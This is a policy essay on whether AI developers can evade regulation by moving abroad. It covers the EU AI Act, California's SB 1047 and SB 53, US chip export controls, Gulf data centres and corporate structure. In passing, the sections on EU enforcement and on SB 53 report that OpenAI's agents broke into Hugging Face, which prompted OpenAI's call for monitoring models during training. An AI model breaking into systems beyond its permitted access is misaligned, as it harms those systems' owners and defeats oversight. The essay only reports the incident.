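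The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative but writes that it now expects providers to have their documents ready.

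Some of the requests concerned safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The Commission has not named the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. Other requests went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training content nor taken part in informal talks with the office.

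Those companies suggest that developers can also respond to the Act by staying in the market and doing nothing, which counts as evasion in Lancieri and colleagues' model. Some of the 30 may have had a good defence, because providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Still, companies that sell in Europe do not necessarily follow its rules.

The Commission's tone hardened after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for providers to get their advanced models under control, and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with particular incidents. The Commission is also building its own secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely on developers' reports, according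 to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

An order to withdraw a model could cost a developer more than a fine. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expected corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year. He said that having to stop using a system until its compliance is proven could hurt a company more than a single penalty. The developer in the earlier example makes €1 billion a year in Europe, so the maximum fine equals a little over seven months of its European profit. A suspension longer than that would cost it more than the fine.

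As of December 2026, these rules are not known to have led to any fine, recall or departure. Four months is a short time for an investigation, so developers still don't know how strictly the Commission will apply its powers.

### Mistral and other European developers

European developers are the first place to look for evidence that the Act is driving development abroad, because they have headquarters and staff in the EU to move. Mistral, the best known of them, still has its headquarters in Paris. In 2025 it announced a large computing centre south of the city, and the Dutch company ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, led a €1.7 billion investment in Mistral.

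Other European developers on the Commission's list of signatories include Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs from Germany and Almawave and Domyn from Italy. None is known to have moved its training or headquarters because of the Act. But Mistral doesn't publish the location of every training run, so it may have trained some models elsewhere.

This is weak evidence about what a licence tied to the place of training would do. Moving would not have freed these companies from the AI Act, so both supporters and opponents of licensing should have expected them to stay.

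### The case that the Act deters investment

Europe could still lose investment even though companies can't escape the Act by moving. The same rules can burden European companies more, because a European start-up usually depends on European customers from the beginning, while an American one can grow at home and deal with the EU's rules later. Investors also have to guess how the rules will develop, because the Commission can change the compute threshold and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

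In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral and ASML, asked the European Commission to delay the Act for two years, arguing that unclear and overlapping rules threatened Europe's competitiveness. The letter is good evidence that executives consider the law a burden. It doesn't show how much investment Europe lost, and companies that want lighter rules have reason to stress the harm. Mistral signed the code of practice within weeks, and ASML invested in Mistral in September.

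Research on the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, provides firmer evidence. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021), in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*, compared venture capital deals in Europe and the United States before and after the law took effect in May 2018, and found that European technology companies received fewer investments and less money relative to American ones afterward. Like the AI Act, the privacy law covers foreign companies that serve Europeans, so companies can't avoid it just by moving abroad. The study supports the claim that such a law can push investment elsewhere, at least for a while. But the AI Act's rules for models affect far fewer companies than the privacy law, which applied to nearly every company that handled personal data.

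Europe was also losing companies long before the AI Act. Mario Draghi's report for the Commission, *The future of European competitiveness* (2024), found that nearly 30 percent of the European start-ups that reached a value of $1 billion between 2008 and 2021 had moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. Draghi attributed this partly to regulation, but also to a shortage of capital for growing companies and a market still divided by national borders. These earlier departures don't show whether the AI Act has led more companies to leave.

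There is no known comparable study of the Act's model rules. Google's planned investment in Finland shows that the rules don't prevent large projects, though Google might have invested more without them.

The rules for AI models also do not apply to most European start-ups, which build on other companies' models. According to the European Commission, a company that adapts an existing model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. The rules for high-risk systems will affect many more of these start-ups, so much of the worry about investment probably concerns those rules. They would remain even if the EU dropped every requirement for frontier models.

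## Have developers carried out threats to leave?

No frontier developer is known to have left a country or an American state because of its AI rules, although OpenAI has raised the possibility several times.

| Date | Warning | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would "cease operating" in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act | He took the remark back two days later. The Act passed in 2024, and OpenAI signed the EU code of practice in 2025 |
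| August 2024 | OpenAI predicted that SB 1047, a Californian safety bill, would make engineers and entrepreneurs leave the state | The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024 |
| August 2025 | OpenAI warned California against liability rules that could push smaller developers out | A milder bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025. OpenAI stayed, and in August 2026 it asked for stricter rules |
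| September 2025 | OpenAI's leaders reportedly discussed leaving California if the state obstructed the company's restructuring | OpenAI denied that it planned to leave, and in October it agreed to keep its headquarters there |

All four warnings involve the same company, so they are a poor guide to how other developers would behave.

### Altman's remark about the EU

Altman made his remark in London on 24 May 2023, while the EU was still drafting the AI Act. As Perrigo (2023) reported in *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns*, his main objection was that the draft might class ChatGPT and GPT-4 as "high risk", which would bring extra safety requirements. He said OpenAI would try to comply, but that there were technical limits to what it could do. Eight days earlier he had asked the US Congress to create an agency to license the most powerful AI systems, with the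 power to revoke licences, so he was not against strict rules in general.

Altman was threatening to stop serving Europeans, not to move any development. Moving would not have freed OpenAI from the Act.

Altman may never have expected to face that choice, because he also said he had heard that the draft would be "pulled back" (DW, 2023). Thierry Breton, the EU's internal market commissioner, replied that there was "no point in attempting blackmail" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). On 26 May, Altman wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave.

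OpenAI's conduct in Italy that spring is better evidence of what it does when a regulator acts. Mukherjee and Coulter's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI says has no plans to leave Europe* reports that Italy's privacy regulator shut ChatGPT down there in March 2023, and that OpenAI brought it back after adding privacy measures. OpenAI made these changes to return to Italy shortly before Altman talked of leaving the EU.

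The final Act set separate duties for providers of general-purpose models and did not automatically class those models as high-risk. This met Altman's stated objection, but many companies and governments were lobbying over the same text, and nobody can show that his remark was decisive.

### SB 1047 and companies outside California

SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have needed protections against theft, a way to shut the model down completely and a written safety plan, but not permission to train. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, said he had rejected proposals for a training licence, according to Transformer's *Wiener*.

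OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener, arguing that the bill would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California "in search of greater opportunity elsewhere". It also quoted Zoe Lofgren, a Californian member of Congress, who saw a real risk that companies would incorporate in other jurisdictions or not release their models in the state. OpenAI did not say that it would leave.

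Brice (2024) reported in *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger* that Wiener called the prediction a "tired argument", because the bill would still apply to companies based elsewhere that served Californians. The text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) supports him, because it defined a developer as whoever first trained a covered model and did not mention where. A company that moved its training to Texas would still have been a developer under the bill, though enforcement would have had the same limits as under SB 53.

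Incorporating elsewhere would have achieved even less, since OpenAI, like many companies based in California, was already a Delaware corporation. Withholding models from Californians, the other possibility Lofgren raised, might have worked for a company with no staff in the state, but the company would have lost one of its largest markets.

Wiener had softened the bill before the final vote. He replaced a criminal penalty for lying to the government with a civil one and dropped a plan for a new regulatory agency, although a smaller board remained. Brice describes these changes as a response to the industry's criticism, which covered much more than the risk that developers would leave. Anthropic, for example, had objected that the state could sue a developer for negligence before any disaster happened. After the changes, Anthropic thought the bill's benefits probably outweighed its harms.

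Governor Gavin Newsom nevertheless vetoed the bill. His main stated reason was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security. Eight members of Congress from California had also urged him to veto it. The prediction that developers would leave may have influenced him, but he did not give it as his reason.

### What OpenAI promised California

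OpenAI's discussions about leaving California in 2025 concerned its corporate restructuring, not AI safety rules. The company was trying to turn its business, which a nonprofit controlled, into a more conventional for-profit company, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was reviewing the plan. The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal* reports that $19 billion of funding was at risk. OpenAI said it had no plans to leave. Its lease of about 800,000 square feet of offices, reported by Bisnow, also made a quick departure less plausible.

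Altman later told Bonta that he would not leave California or sue the state if Bonta blocked the plan, according to Asianet Newsable's summary of another Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI had spent months stressing its importance to the state's economy, which the Journal took as a hint of what California stood to lose. Bonta had been ready to sue, but dropped his opposition after OpenAI made several promises.

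One of those promises was to stay in California. MLex's *California AG won't oppose OpenAI's recapitalization* (2025) summarises the attorney general's announcement as saying that OpenAI "will remain in California", but the agreement itself is weaker. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI will keep the headquarters of both the nonprofit and the company there, subject to the nonprofit board's ability to advance its mission and both boards' duties under Delaware law. The nonprofit must also give the attorney general 21 days' written notice before it consents to moving either headquarters out of the state.

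OpenAI's agreement includes a notice period for a move, which implies that it doesn't rule one out. The notice period gives the attorney general time to investigate, with experts paid for by the nonprofit, and perhaps to go to court, but it doesn't give him an explicit veto. The promise also covers only OpenAI's headquarters. The company can train its models wherever it likes, and it has trained recent ones in Texas.

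The case does show that a state will bargain over a company's presence. OpenAI promised to stay, which Bonta wanted, but the promise had value only because it seemed possible that the company would leave.

### From opposing SB 53 to asking for more

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. Its head of global affairs, Lehane, warned Governor Newsom that California could go from leading in AI to lagging behind other states or even countries. SB 53 was much milder than SB 1047. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *What They Are Saying* describes SB 53 as following the recommendations of experts Newsom had convened, and a California State Assembly analysis records changes made "to address opposition concerns".

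After the law took effect in January 2026, OpenAI argued over whether it was complying rather than whether to stay. In February, a watchdog group accused it of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied.

On 21 August 2026, two years after its letter against SB 1047, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor new models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as a model breaking into computer systems. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. These rules would reach much further into development than the ones OpenAI had opposed a year earlier. The request came a month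 after OpenAI learned that its models had broken into Hugging Face.

OpenAI said its own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", so it was asking the state to impose on its competitors a burden it had already accepted. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the proposal could create a "moat" protecting established companies, but that the protections might also be necessary. OpenAI's support is therefore good evidence that it can tolerate such rules, but much weaker evidence that smaller developers can.

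The following month OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters. This was only a partial reversal. OpenAI had asked for federal licensing in 2023 and told Wiener in 2024 that Washington should regulate frontier models, but in 2025 Lehane had proposed a federal scheme based on voluntary cooperation. Anthropic's draft bill would also make federal rules mandatory, which was a smaller change for Anthropic because it had cautiously favoured the amended SB 1047.

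OpenAI is not known to have withdrawn its warning to the British government that developers could leave over copyright. In the debate over OpenAI's latest proposals for California, however, Kimura was concerned that small developers would fall behind, not that they would leave.

A national law would also make the threat harder to carry out. A developer that left the United States would risk losing customers, investors and access to chips. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that the government could block the move. If so, the post concludes, companies can no longer use relocation as leverage.

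### Why an empty threat can work

A developer knows roughly what leaving would cost, but a government doesn't, because the cost depends on private information such as the developer's profits in each market, its contract terms and how many of its researchers would agree to move. The developer in the earlier example would lose $10 billion a year by leaving its home market to avoid rules that cost it $1.6 billion. It would never leave, but a legislature that didn't know about the $10 billion might believe it would.

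Suppose a developer's presence is worth $1 billion a year to a state, which is about what OpenAI claims to contribute to California. The legislature values the extra safety of a strict rule over a mild one at $80 million a year. It thinks one developer in ten would leave over the strict rule, but can't tell which. The expected loss from the strict rule is a tenth of $1 billion, or $100 million a year, so the legislature chooses the mild rule, even though nine developers in ten would have stayed under the strict one.

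If developers lose nothing by threatening to leave, all of them have a reason to do it, including the nine that would stay, because a developer that said nothing would reveal that it didn't intend to go. The legislature therefore learns nothing from a threat and still puts the chance of a departure at one in ten, which is high enough for it to choose the mild rule.

The result depends on how likely the legislature thinks the developer is to leave. If it thought only one developer in twenty would leave, the expected loss would be $50 million, and it would pass the strict rule. Long office leases and large local data centres should lower its estimate, as should a law that continues to apply after the developer moves. Buying land or hiring staff in another country should raise it, because a developer that was bluffing would be less willing to spend the money.

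Threats also have drawbacks for the companies that make them. Altman's remark angered the people writing the law, and a company that keeps withdrawing its threats will find it harder to make the next one believable.

Some companies outside AI have carried out their threats to leave, so legislators can't assume that every threat is empty. In May 2020, after a county kept Tesla's California car factory closed during the pandemic, Elon Musk said he would move the company's headquarters out of the state. Tesla moved its headquarters to Texas the following year, but it kept the California factory open and in 2023 chose the state for its engineering headquarters.

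According to Abiri, the claim that safety rules make a country lose its lead persists because it suits companies that want less oversight and politicians who want a simple story. Those motives are a reason to ask for evidence, but a company's warning can be true even if its motive is selfish.

### Why the absence of departures proves little

When a legislature gives in to a developer's threat to leave, it doesn't find out whether the developer would have left. Suppose one in five developers that threatened to leave would do so if a strict rule passed unchanged, but legislatures drop or soften three-quarters of such rules. Only one threat in 20 would then end in a departure. Someone who followed four threats would have about an 81 percent chance of seeing no departures, and might wrongly conclude that developers never mean their threats.

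In California, Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and Bonta let OpenAI restructure. The EU changed the part of its draft that Altman had complained about. These cases don't show what OpenAI would have done if the governments had decided otherwise. They also don't prove that the threats worked, since the governments had other reasons for their decisions.

SB 53 and the AI Act are more informative because they took effect. OpenAI kept its headquarters in California under SB 53 and kept selling in Europe under the AI Act, so a developer will tolerate rules that strict. But neither law requires a licence to train a model, and OpenAI could not have escaped either by training abroad.

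## Could frontier training move to the Gulf under US chip export controls?

If the United States licensed only training on its soil, the Gulf would be one of the few places that could attract American developers. Data centres open about as quickly in the UAE as in the United States, and Gulf governments have plenty of energy and money. But Gulf countries don't make advanced chips. A developer training there would almost certainly use American ones, and the US government decides who can receive them.

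### How American controls follow a chip abroad

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs American export controls, which can apply even to a chip that has never been in the United States. Nvidia designs its chips in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, so a server can travel from Taiwan to Abu Dhabi without passing through an American port.

The foreign direct product rule applies American law to foreign-made goods, including servers, that are made directly from certain American technology or software, or in a factory whose essential equipment was. Leading chip factories outside China depend on American tools, so buying from a non-American designer seldom avoids the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revised its chip controls in November 2026 but kept the rule's worldwide scope for advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster's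 *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Once a chip is under American law, the exporter has to classify it. The strictest category for AI chips, 3A090.a, depends mainly on a score called total processing performance, which is the trillions of operations the chip can do per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. A chip that scores 4,800 or more belongs in the category, as do some lower-scoring chips with high performance for their area. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, can do about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. Servers that contain controlled chips have their own category, 4A090, so exporters can't avoid the controls by shipping chips inside a finished machine.

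The exporter then looks up the destination's BIS country group. A:5 contains close partners, D:5 contains countries under an American arms embargo, including China, and D:1 and D:4 contain countries that raise concerns about national security or missile technology. BIS requires a licence to send the most powerful chips to a country in any of the three D groups, unless the country is also on a list of partners. The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) puts the number of countries covered by this requirement at about 40 before November, when BIS added five more and restricted renting chips to Chinese companies. Norway was not among these countries, so the developer in the earlier example could have sent its chips there without a licence.

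The licence requirement also depends on who owns the recipient. According to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), an exporter needs a licence to supply any company that is headquartered in a D:5 country or whose ultimate parent, the company at the top of its ownership chain, is headquartered in one. A Chinese company therefore can't avoid the requirement by ordering through a Norwegian subsidiary.

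The controls still apply after delivery. A company in Abu Dhabi that has received a server may need American permission to send it on to Kazakhstan (a re-export) or sell it to another company in Dubai (an in-country transfer). Since November, chips already installed abroad can also need a new authorisation if their owner starts using them for restricted customers, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

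None of these steps concerns the safety of the model the chips will train. But the US government once planned to use the same controls to limit how much computing power American companies could install abroad.

### The rule that would have capped computing abroad

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, a few days before it left office. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes one of the rule's aims as keeping most AI data centres in the United States and allied countries.

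The rule had three tiers. The United States and 18 allies, such as Britain, Japan and Germany, could trade chips with few restrictions. China and other countries under an arms embargo could get almost none. All other countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia, faced limits on how many chips they could import.

Large American companies could apply for a general authorisation to build data centres abroad without a licence for each shipment. In return, they had to keep at least half their AI computing power in the United States. They could put no more than a quarter of it outside the allied countries, and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside that group. A company with a million identical chips would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States and could have sent up to 70,000 to the UAE.

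These limits would have made it very hard for an American company to move its frontier training to the Gulf. OpenAI's next training run is estimated to need about 3 kilowatts per chip, including cooling. At that rate, a one-gigawatt data centre holds about 330,000 chips. A company that filled one in the UAE would have needed nearly 5 million chips worldwide to stay within the 7 percent limit.

The rule also controlled the export of unpublished model weights trained with more than 10^26 operations. It could apply to models trained outside the United States on American chips, so a company that trained such a model in Abu Dhabi might have needed American permission to send the weights elsewhere, though developers from the US and its allies had broad exemptions.

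Companies never had to comply with the caps. On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It did so in a press release, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by GAO, Congress's audit office. BIS said the rule would harm relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status", Kharon reports. The rule stayed on the books until BIS formally rescinded most of it on 19 November 2026.

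The rescission also removed the export category for model weights. No American rule now limits what share of its computing power a company can put abroad. The Diffusion Rule shows how a government could write such a limit and base it on all of a company's chips worldwide.

### What the Gulf has planned and what it has built

Two days after the administration gave up the Diffusion Rule, President Trump attended the unveiling in Abu Dhabi of a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called it the largest such project outside the United States. Its first gigawatt is Stargate UAE, which the Emirati company G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank for about $30 billion.

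In return, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. The agreement therefore helped pay for computing power in the United States, although opponents of licensing expect the country to lose it.

Saudi Arabia's main AI company, Humain, belongs to the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. EnterpriseAM, a Middle Eastern business news service, reports that in 2025 the US approved Humain and the UAE's G42 to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. The UAE has since received much broader access.

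| | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Main company | G42, with its subsidiary Core42 | Humain |
| Long-term plan | 5 GW | More than 6 GW by 2034 |
| Nearer projects | Stargate UAE, 1 GW, with the first 200 MW due in 2026 | An 84 MW project with Nvidia |
| Chips approved in 2025 | Up to 35,000 GB300s | Up to 35,000 GB300s |
| Permission now | No licence needed until 6 April 2027 | A licence that the US can revoke |
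| Chips delivered | No public count known | No public count known |

The 2025 approvals would not have been enough to train the largest current models at the usual speed. A GB300 module combines two graphics processors, so 35,000 modules would contain 70,000 processors. Training GPT-6 Astra took more than 100,000.

Only the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE are almost finished, according to El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*. At 3 kilowatts a chip, they would power about 67,000 chips. With that many chips of the kind it used, the Astra run would have taken 135 to 180 days instead of Infobae's estimate of 90 to 120. The full gigawatt could do the same run in about a month, but it would power fewer than the 400,000 chips expected for OpenAI's next run.

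The partners may not intend to train frontier models there. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said the finished site could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. This suggests much of the site will run existing models for local users.

The rest of the region's plans are further off. The Middle East has about 1 gigawatt of data centre capacity, with 2.2 gigawatts under construction and another 12 planned, according to figures from the property company JLL cited by EnterpriseAM. Amazon's New Carlisle site alone has about as much capacity as the whole region today.

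### The July 2026 rule

In July 2026, BIS moved the UAE from country group D:4 to A:5, which includes close American allies. Crowell & Moring (2026) describe this as one of the largest expansions of export flexibility for a Middle Eastern partner in recent years. But the rule itself, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), still requires a licence for AI chips going to the UAE, except for certain recipients.

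| Recipient in the UAE | Access to advanced AI chips | When it expires |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, but not state-owned companies or contractors | No licence needed | No date given |
| G42 and Core42 | No licence needed | 6 April 2027, unless BIS gives notice otherwise |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No licence needed | No date given |
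| MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund | Licence needed; BIS intends to review applications favourably | Depends on the licence |
| Other companies, including Anthropic | Licence or individual approval needed | Depends on the permission |

The exemption applies only if the company receiving the chips and every end user are on the approved list. BIS can still require a licence based on who will use the chips or for what purpose, for example if the chips would support a foreign military's intelligence work.

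G42 and Core42 will have to apply to keep their status if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027, according to BIS's introduction to the rule. BIS doesn't explain what becoming a US company means. June Park, a political economist, told EnterpriseAM that it could mean moving their headquarters to the United States, putting them under an American parent or changing their shareholders. She thinks Abu Dhabi is more likely to try to keep the current arrangement than to restructure the companies.

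The condition appears only in the introduction. Under the binding text, the authorisation ends on 6 April unless BIS gives notice otherwise, so BIS would probably have to act even if the companies had become American by then. If they apply instead, the Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The rule contains no test that would entitle them to approval.

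The eight American companies' access is more secure because it has no expiry date. But BIS lists them as "U.S.-headquartered AI companies", so one that moved its headquarters to Abu Dhabi to escape American rules could lose the right to receive chips there without a licence.

BIS can also change the list quickly. It put the July rule into effect without asking for public comments, because Congress has exempted export rules from the usual procedure, and it could presumably remove a company the same way. Political pressure to remove one may grow when Democrats take control of Congress in January. An Abu Dhabi company bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business. Democratic lawmakers have questioned whether the deal influenced the chip approvals, and EnterpriseAM reported before the midterm elections that they planned to investigate if they won.

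For now, though, the July rule sets no safety conditions on the models that approved companies train. If Congress required a licence only for training inside the United States and changed nothing else, OpenAI could train a model at Stargate UAE on chips it needed no permission to import.

### Cheap energy and the risk of attack

The UAE can offer a developer electricity sooner than most countries. In the United States, about 2,300 gigawatts of projects are waiting for grid connections, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026), an article in the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National. In the UAE, state-backed companies plan the power stations, the grid and much of the demand together. The newspaper considers this coordination harder for competitors to copy than the energy itself.

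The UAE still has to build most of the power it would need. It used about 173 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, of which data centres used 3. At full load, Stargate UAE alone would need almost three times as much electricity as all the country's data centres use today. The full 5-gigawatt campus would raise national consumption by about a quarter.

Two of the new power projects are large enough to matter for frontier training. One combines 5.2 gigawatts of solar panels with 19 gigawatt-hours of batteries and is meant to supply 1 gigawatt day and night from 2027. The other is a 1-gigawatt gas plant specifically for data centres.

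Gulf investment is a weaker reason for a developer to move, because the developer can receive it at home. MGX has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI without requiring any of them to leave the United States. Core42 is also expanding in the United States, from 18 to 60 megawatts at Lake Mariner in New York.

War has made the UAE a riskier place to build. In March 2026, Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon said in September that it could not restore data that customers had stored in only one of its Emirati zones. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a possible target and showing a map of its supposed location. A former commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guards warned in October that data centres in the region could be targets if the conflict resumed.

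Six people familiar with the project told Reuters that the UAE was revising its plans for the 5-gigawatt campus. Four of them expected it to become a network of smaller sites across the country, and officials were also considering air defences and underground buildings. G42 said that work was progressing as planned, and the first gigawatt is still going ahead.

Spreading the UAE's chips across more sites would protect its computing power as a whole but make it less useful for frontier training, which works best when the chips are close together. Each extra site would also need its own grid connection, cooling and backup power. Smaller sites would suit a company that mainly wanted to run models for customers.

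The risk of an attack could offset part of what a developer saves by avoiding a licence. By Phillips-Robins and colleagues' figures, a one-gigawatt site might earn about $2 billion a month. If there were a 5 percent chance each year of an attack closing the site for six months, the expected loss would be $600 million a year, not counting damage to the chips. That is more than a third of the $1.6 billion a year that a slow licence cost the developer in the earlier example. Nobody knows the real probability, and some companies evidently consider the risk acceptable.

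### Trump's threat to tax foreign data centres

The US government could also use taxes to discourage companies from building data centres abroad. At a news conference on 20 November 2026, Trump said that American companies would face "a tremendous tax" if they did so. According to *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026), he singled out a project in Finland and claimed that China would otherwise take all the data centres. He admitted that he had not yet told his officials about the plan.

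He gave no tax rate or starting date and did not say which companies would have to pay, so it is unclear whether the tax would cover Stargate UAE, which he had helped unveil, or the eight companies that his administration had exempted from chip licences four months earlier.

Trump probably can't impose such a tax alone, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax (Bragg, 2026, *Trump floats major tax on U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas*). A tariff would be an odd substitute, because a data centre in Finland isn't an import. The Supreme Court also ruled in 2026 that the president can't use a 1977 emergency powers law to impose tariffs (IBTimes UK, 2026, *Can Trump Actually Impose a 'Tremendous Tax' on US Tech Firms*). Other laws might let him restrict foreign investment by American companies, but he has not named one.

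The tax was only a threat on 26 November, according to The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity*, and no bill, order or rule to impose it is known to have followed. If Congress passed the tax, even a moderate one-off rate of 10 percent would add $3 billion to the cost of a $30 billion data centre, equal to nearly two years of the savings from escaping the slow licence.

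Congress could, however, push construction abroad. Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026) reports that Senator Ron Wyden, who will chair the Senate Finance Committee from January, has drafted a tax on income from data centre services and wants to end several tax breaks for data centres. The tax would give companies a reason to build abroad if it covered only sites in the United States, but it would have less effect on where they built if it covered American companies' data centre income worldwide.

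Companies planning Gulf projects now have to allow for such changes. David Bach, president of the Swiss business school IMD, told The National that unpredictable American policy was a risk for the Gulf but also "a tremendous opportunity", because businesses are looking for more stable places. His argument is more plausible for ordinary cloud services than for frontier training, which needs a continuing supply of the best American chips.

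### Whether the Gulf is becoming more independent

Mohammed Soliman, of the Middle East Institute in Washington, makes the best case that it is. He told EnterpriseAM that autonomy is a matter of degree, and that the Gulf gains more by becoming a necessary part of America's computing network. OpenAI, Oracle and other American companies want the region's energy and customers, and Gulf funds own shares in several of them. A president who cut off the chips would therefore hurt American companies too. Soliman expects this "lock-in" to prevent a complete reversal even under Democrats.

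Events since 2025 partly support him. While Iran was attacking the region, the UAE went from a limited approval to buy chips to licence-free access for its main AI companies. Chips that have already arrived also keep working if a permission expires, and the Gulf can run openly published models on them without an American developer's help.

But installed chips fall behind quickly. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months from 2019 to 2025. If that pace continued and the US stopped supplying a Gulf site that matched the world's largest, the site would have only a quarter of the leader's computing power after 18 months. It could keep serving customers for years, but it would soon be too small for frontier training.

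The Gulf also has no good alternative supplier. AMD and Qualcomm need the same US permission as Nvidia to sell there. Buying from Huawei would break the UAE's promise to reduce its AI ties with China, and the UAE would probably lose access to Nvidia's chips. The bargaining power Soliman describes is real, but it comes from the Gulf's ties to the United States, and the Gulf would lose much of it by hosting developers that the US government was trying to control.

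American developers who train models in the Gulf therefore remain under US control, though the US government doesn't currently use that control to make models safer. It could do so by requiring companies to hold a training licence before they receive chips in the UAE. BIS would need to justify this on grounds of national security or foreign policy, which might lead to a court case. The government would have a good argument if it had just persuaded Congress to license frontier training because of its dangers.

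Other countries could not do the same. If Britain introduced a training licence and a British developer moved its training to Abu Dhabi, the British government would have no control over the chip supply there. It would have to persuade the United States to intervene, or apply its own rules to any model sold in Britain.

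## Can a developer escape by moving its headquarters or using a foreign subsidiary?

An American developer that trained a model in Abu Dhabi would probably do it through a local subsidiary that owned or rented the data centre, while the parent company in San Francisco decided what to train there. A developer that wanted more distance from American law could put the whole group under a foreign parent, or some of its staff could resign and found a new company abroad. The table shows which kinds of American rule would still apply.

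| Change | Rule about the place of training | Rule about control | Rule about sale | Rule about chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training through a foreign subsidiary | No longer applies | Usually still applies, through the parent | Still applies | Still applies |
| Moving the parent company abroad | Still applies to any training left in the United States | Depends on the wording, but probably applies while American staff direct the training | Still applies | Still applies, and access may get worse |
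| Founding a new company abroad | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply if the old company has no control over the new one | Applies if it sells in the United States | Applies if it uses American chips |

Setting up a foreign subsidiary costs the least of these changes and achieves the least. It escapes a licence that covers only training in the United States, but the developer could also escape that licence by training abroad itself. Moving the parent company's headquarters may involve little more than paperwork, and it matters only under rules that depend on where the parent is headquartered. A new company can escape a rule based on control, but it starts without the old company's models, chips and customers.

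### How the law counts a group of companies

California's SB 53 applies its $500 million revenue threshold to a developer "together with its affiliates." An affiliate is a company that controls the developer, that the developer controls, or that has the same owner. Suppose a Norwegian subsidiary trains the models and earns $50 million from its own customers, while its American parent earns $2 billion. On its own, the subsidiary is far below the threshold, but the law counts their combined revenue of $2.05 billion.

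The affiliate rule determines only how large a developer is. The developer is whoever trained the model or began to train it. If engineers in San Francisco started the training run, their employer is a developer in its own right, wherever the chips are. California would have a weaker case against the parent company if the Norwegian subsidiary had its own researchers and made its own decisions.

American courts generally treat a parent and its subsidiary as separate. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a case about pollution from a chemical plant, the Supreme Court held that a parent is not liable for a subsidiary's actions just because it owns the subsidiary, but that it is liable if it ran the plant itself. A developer could therefore gain some protection from an independent subsidiary, but it would have to give up day-to-day control of its most important work.

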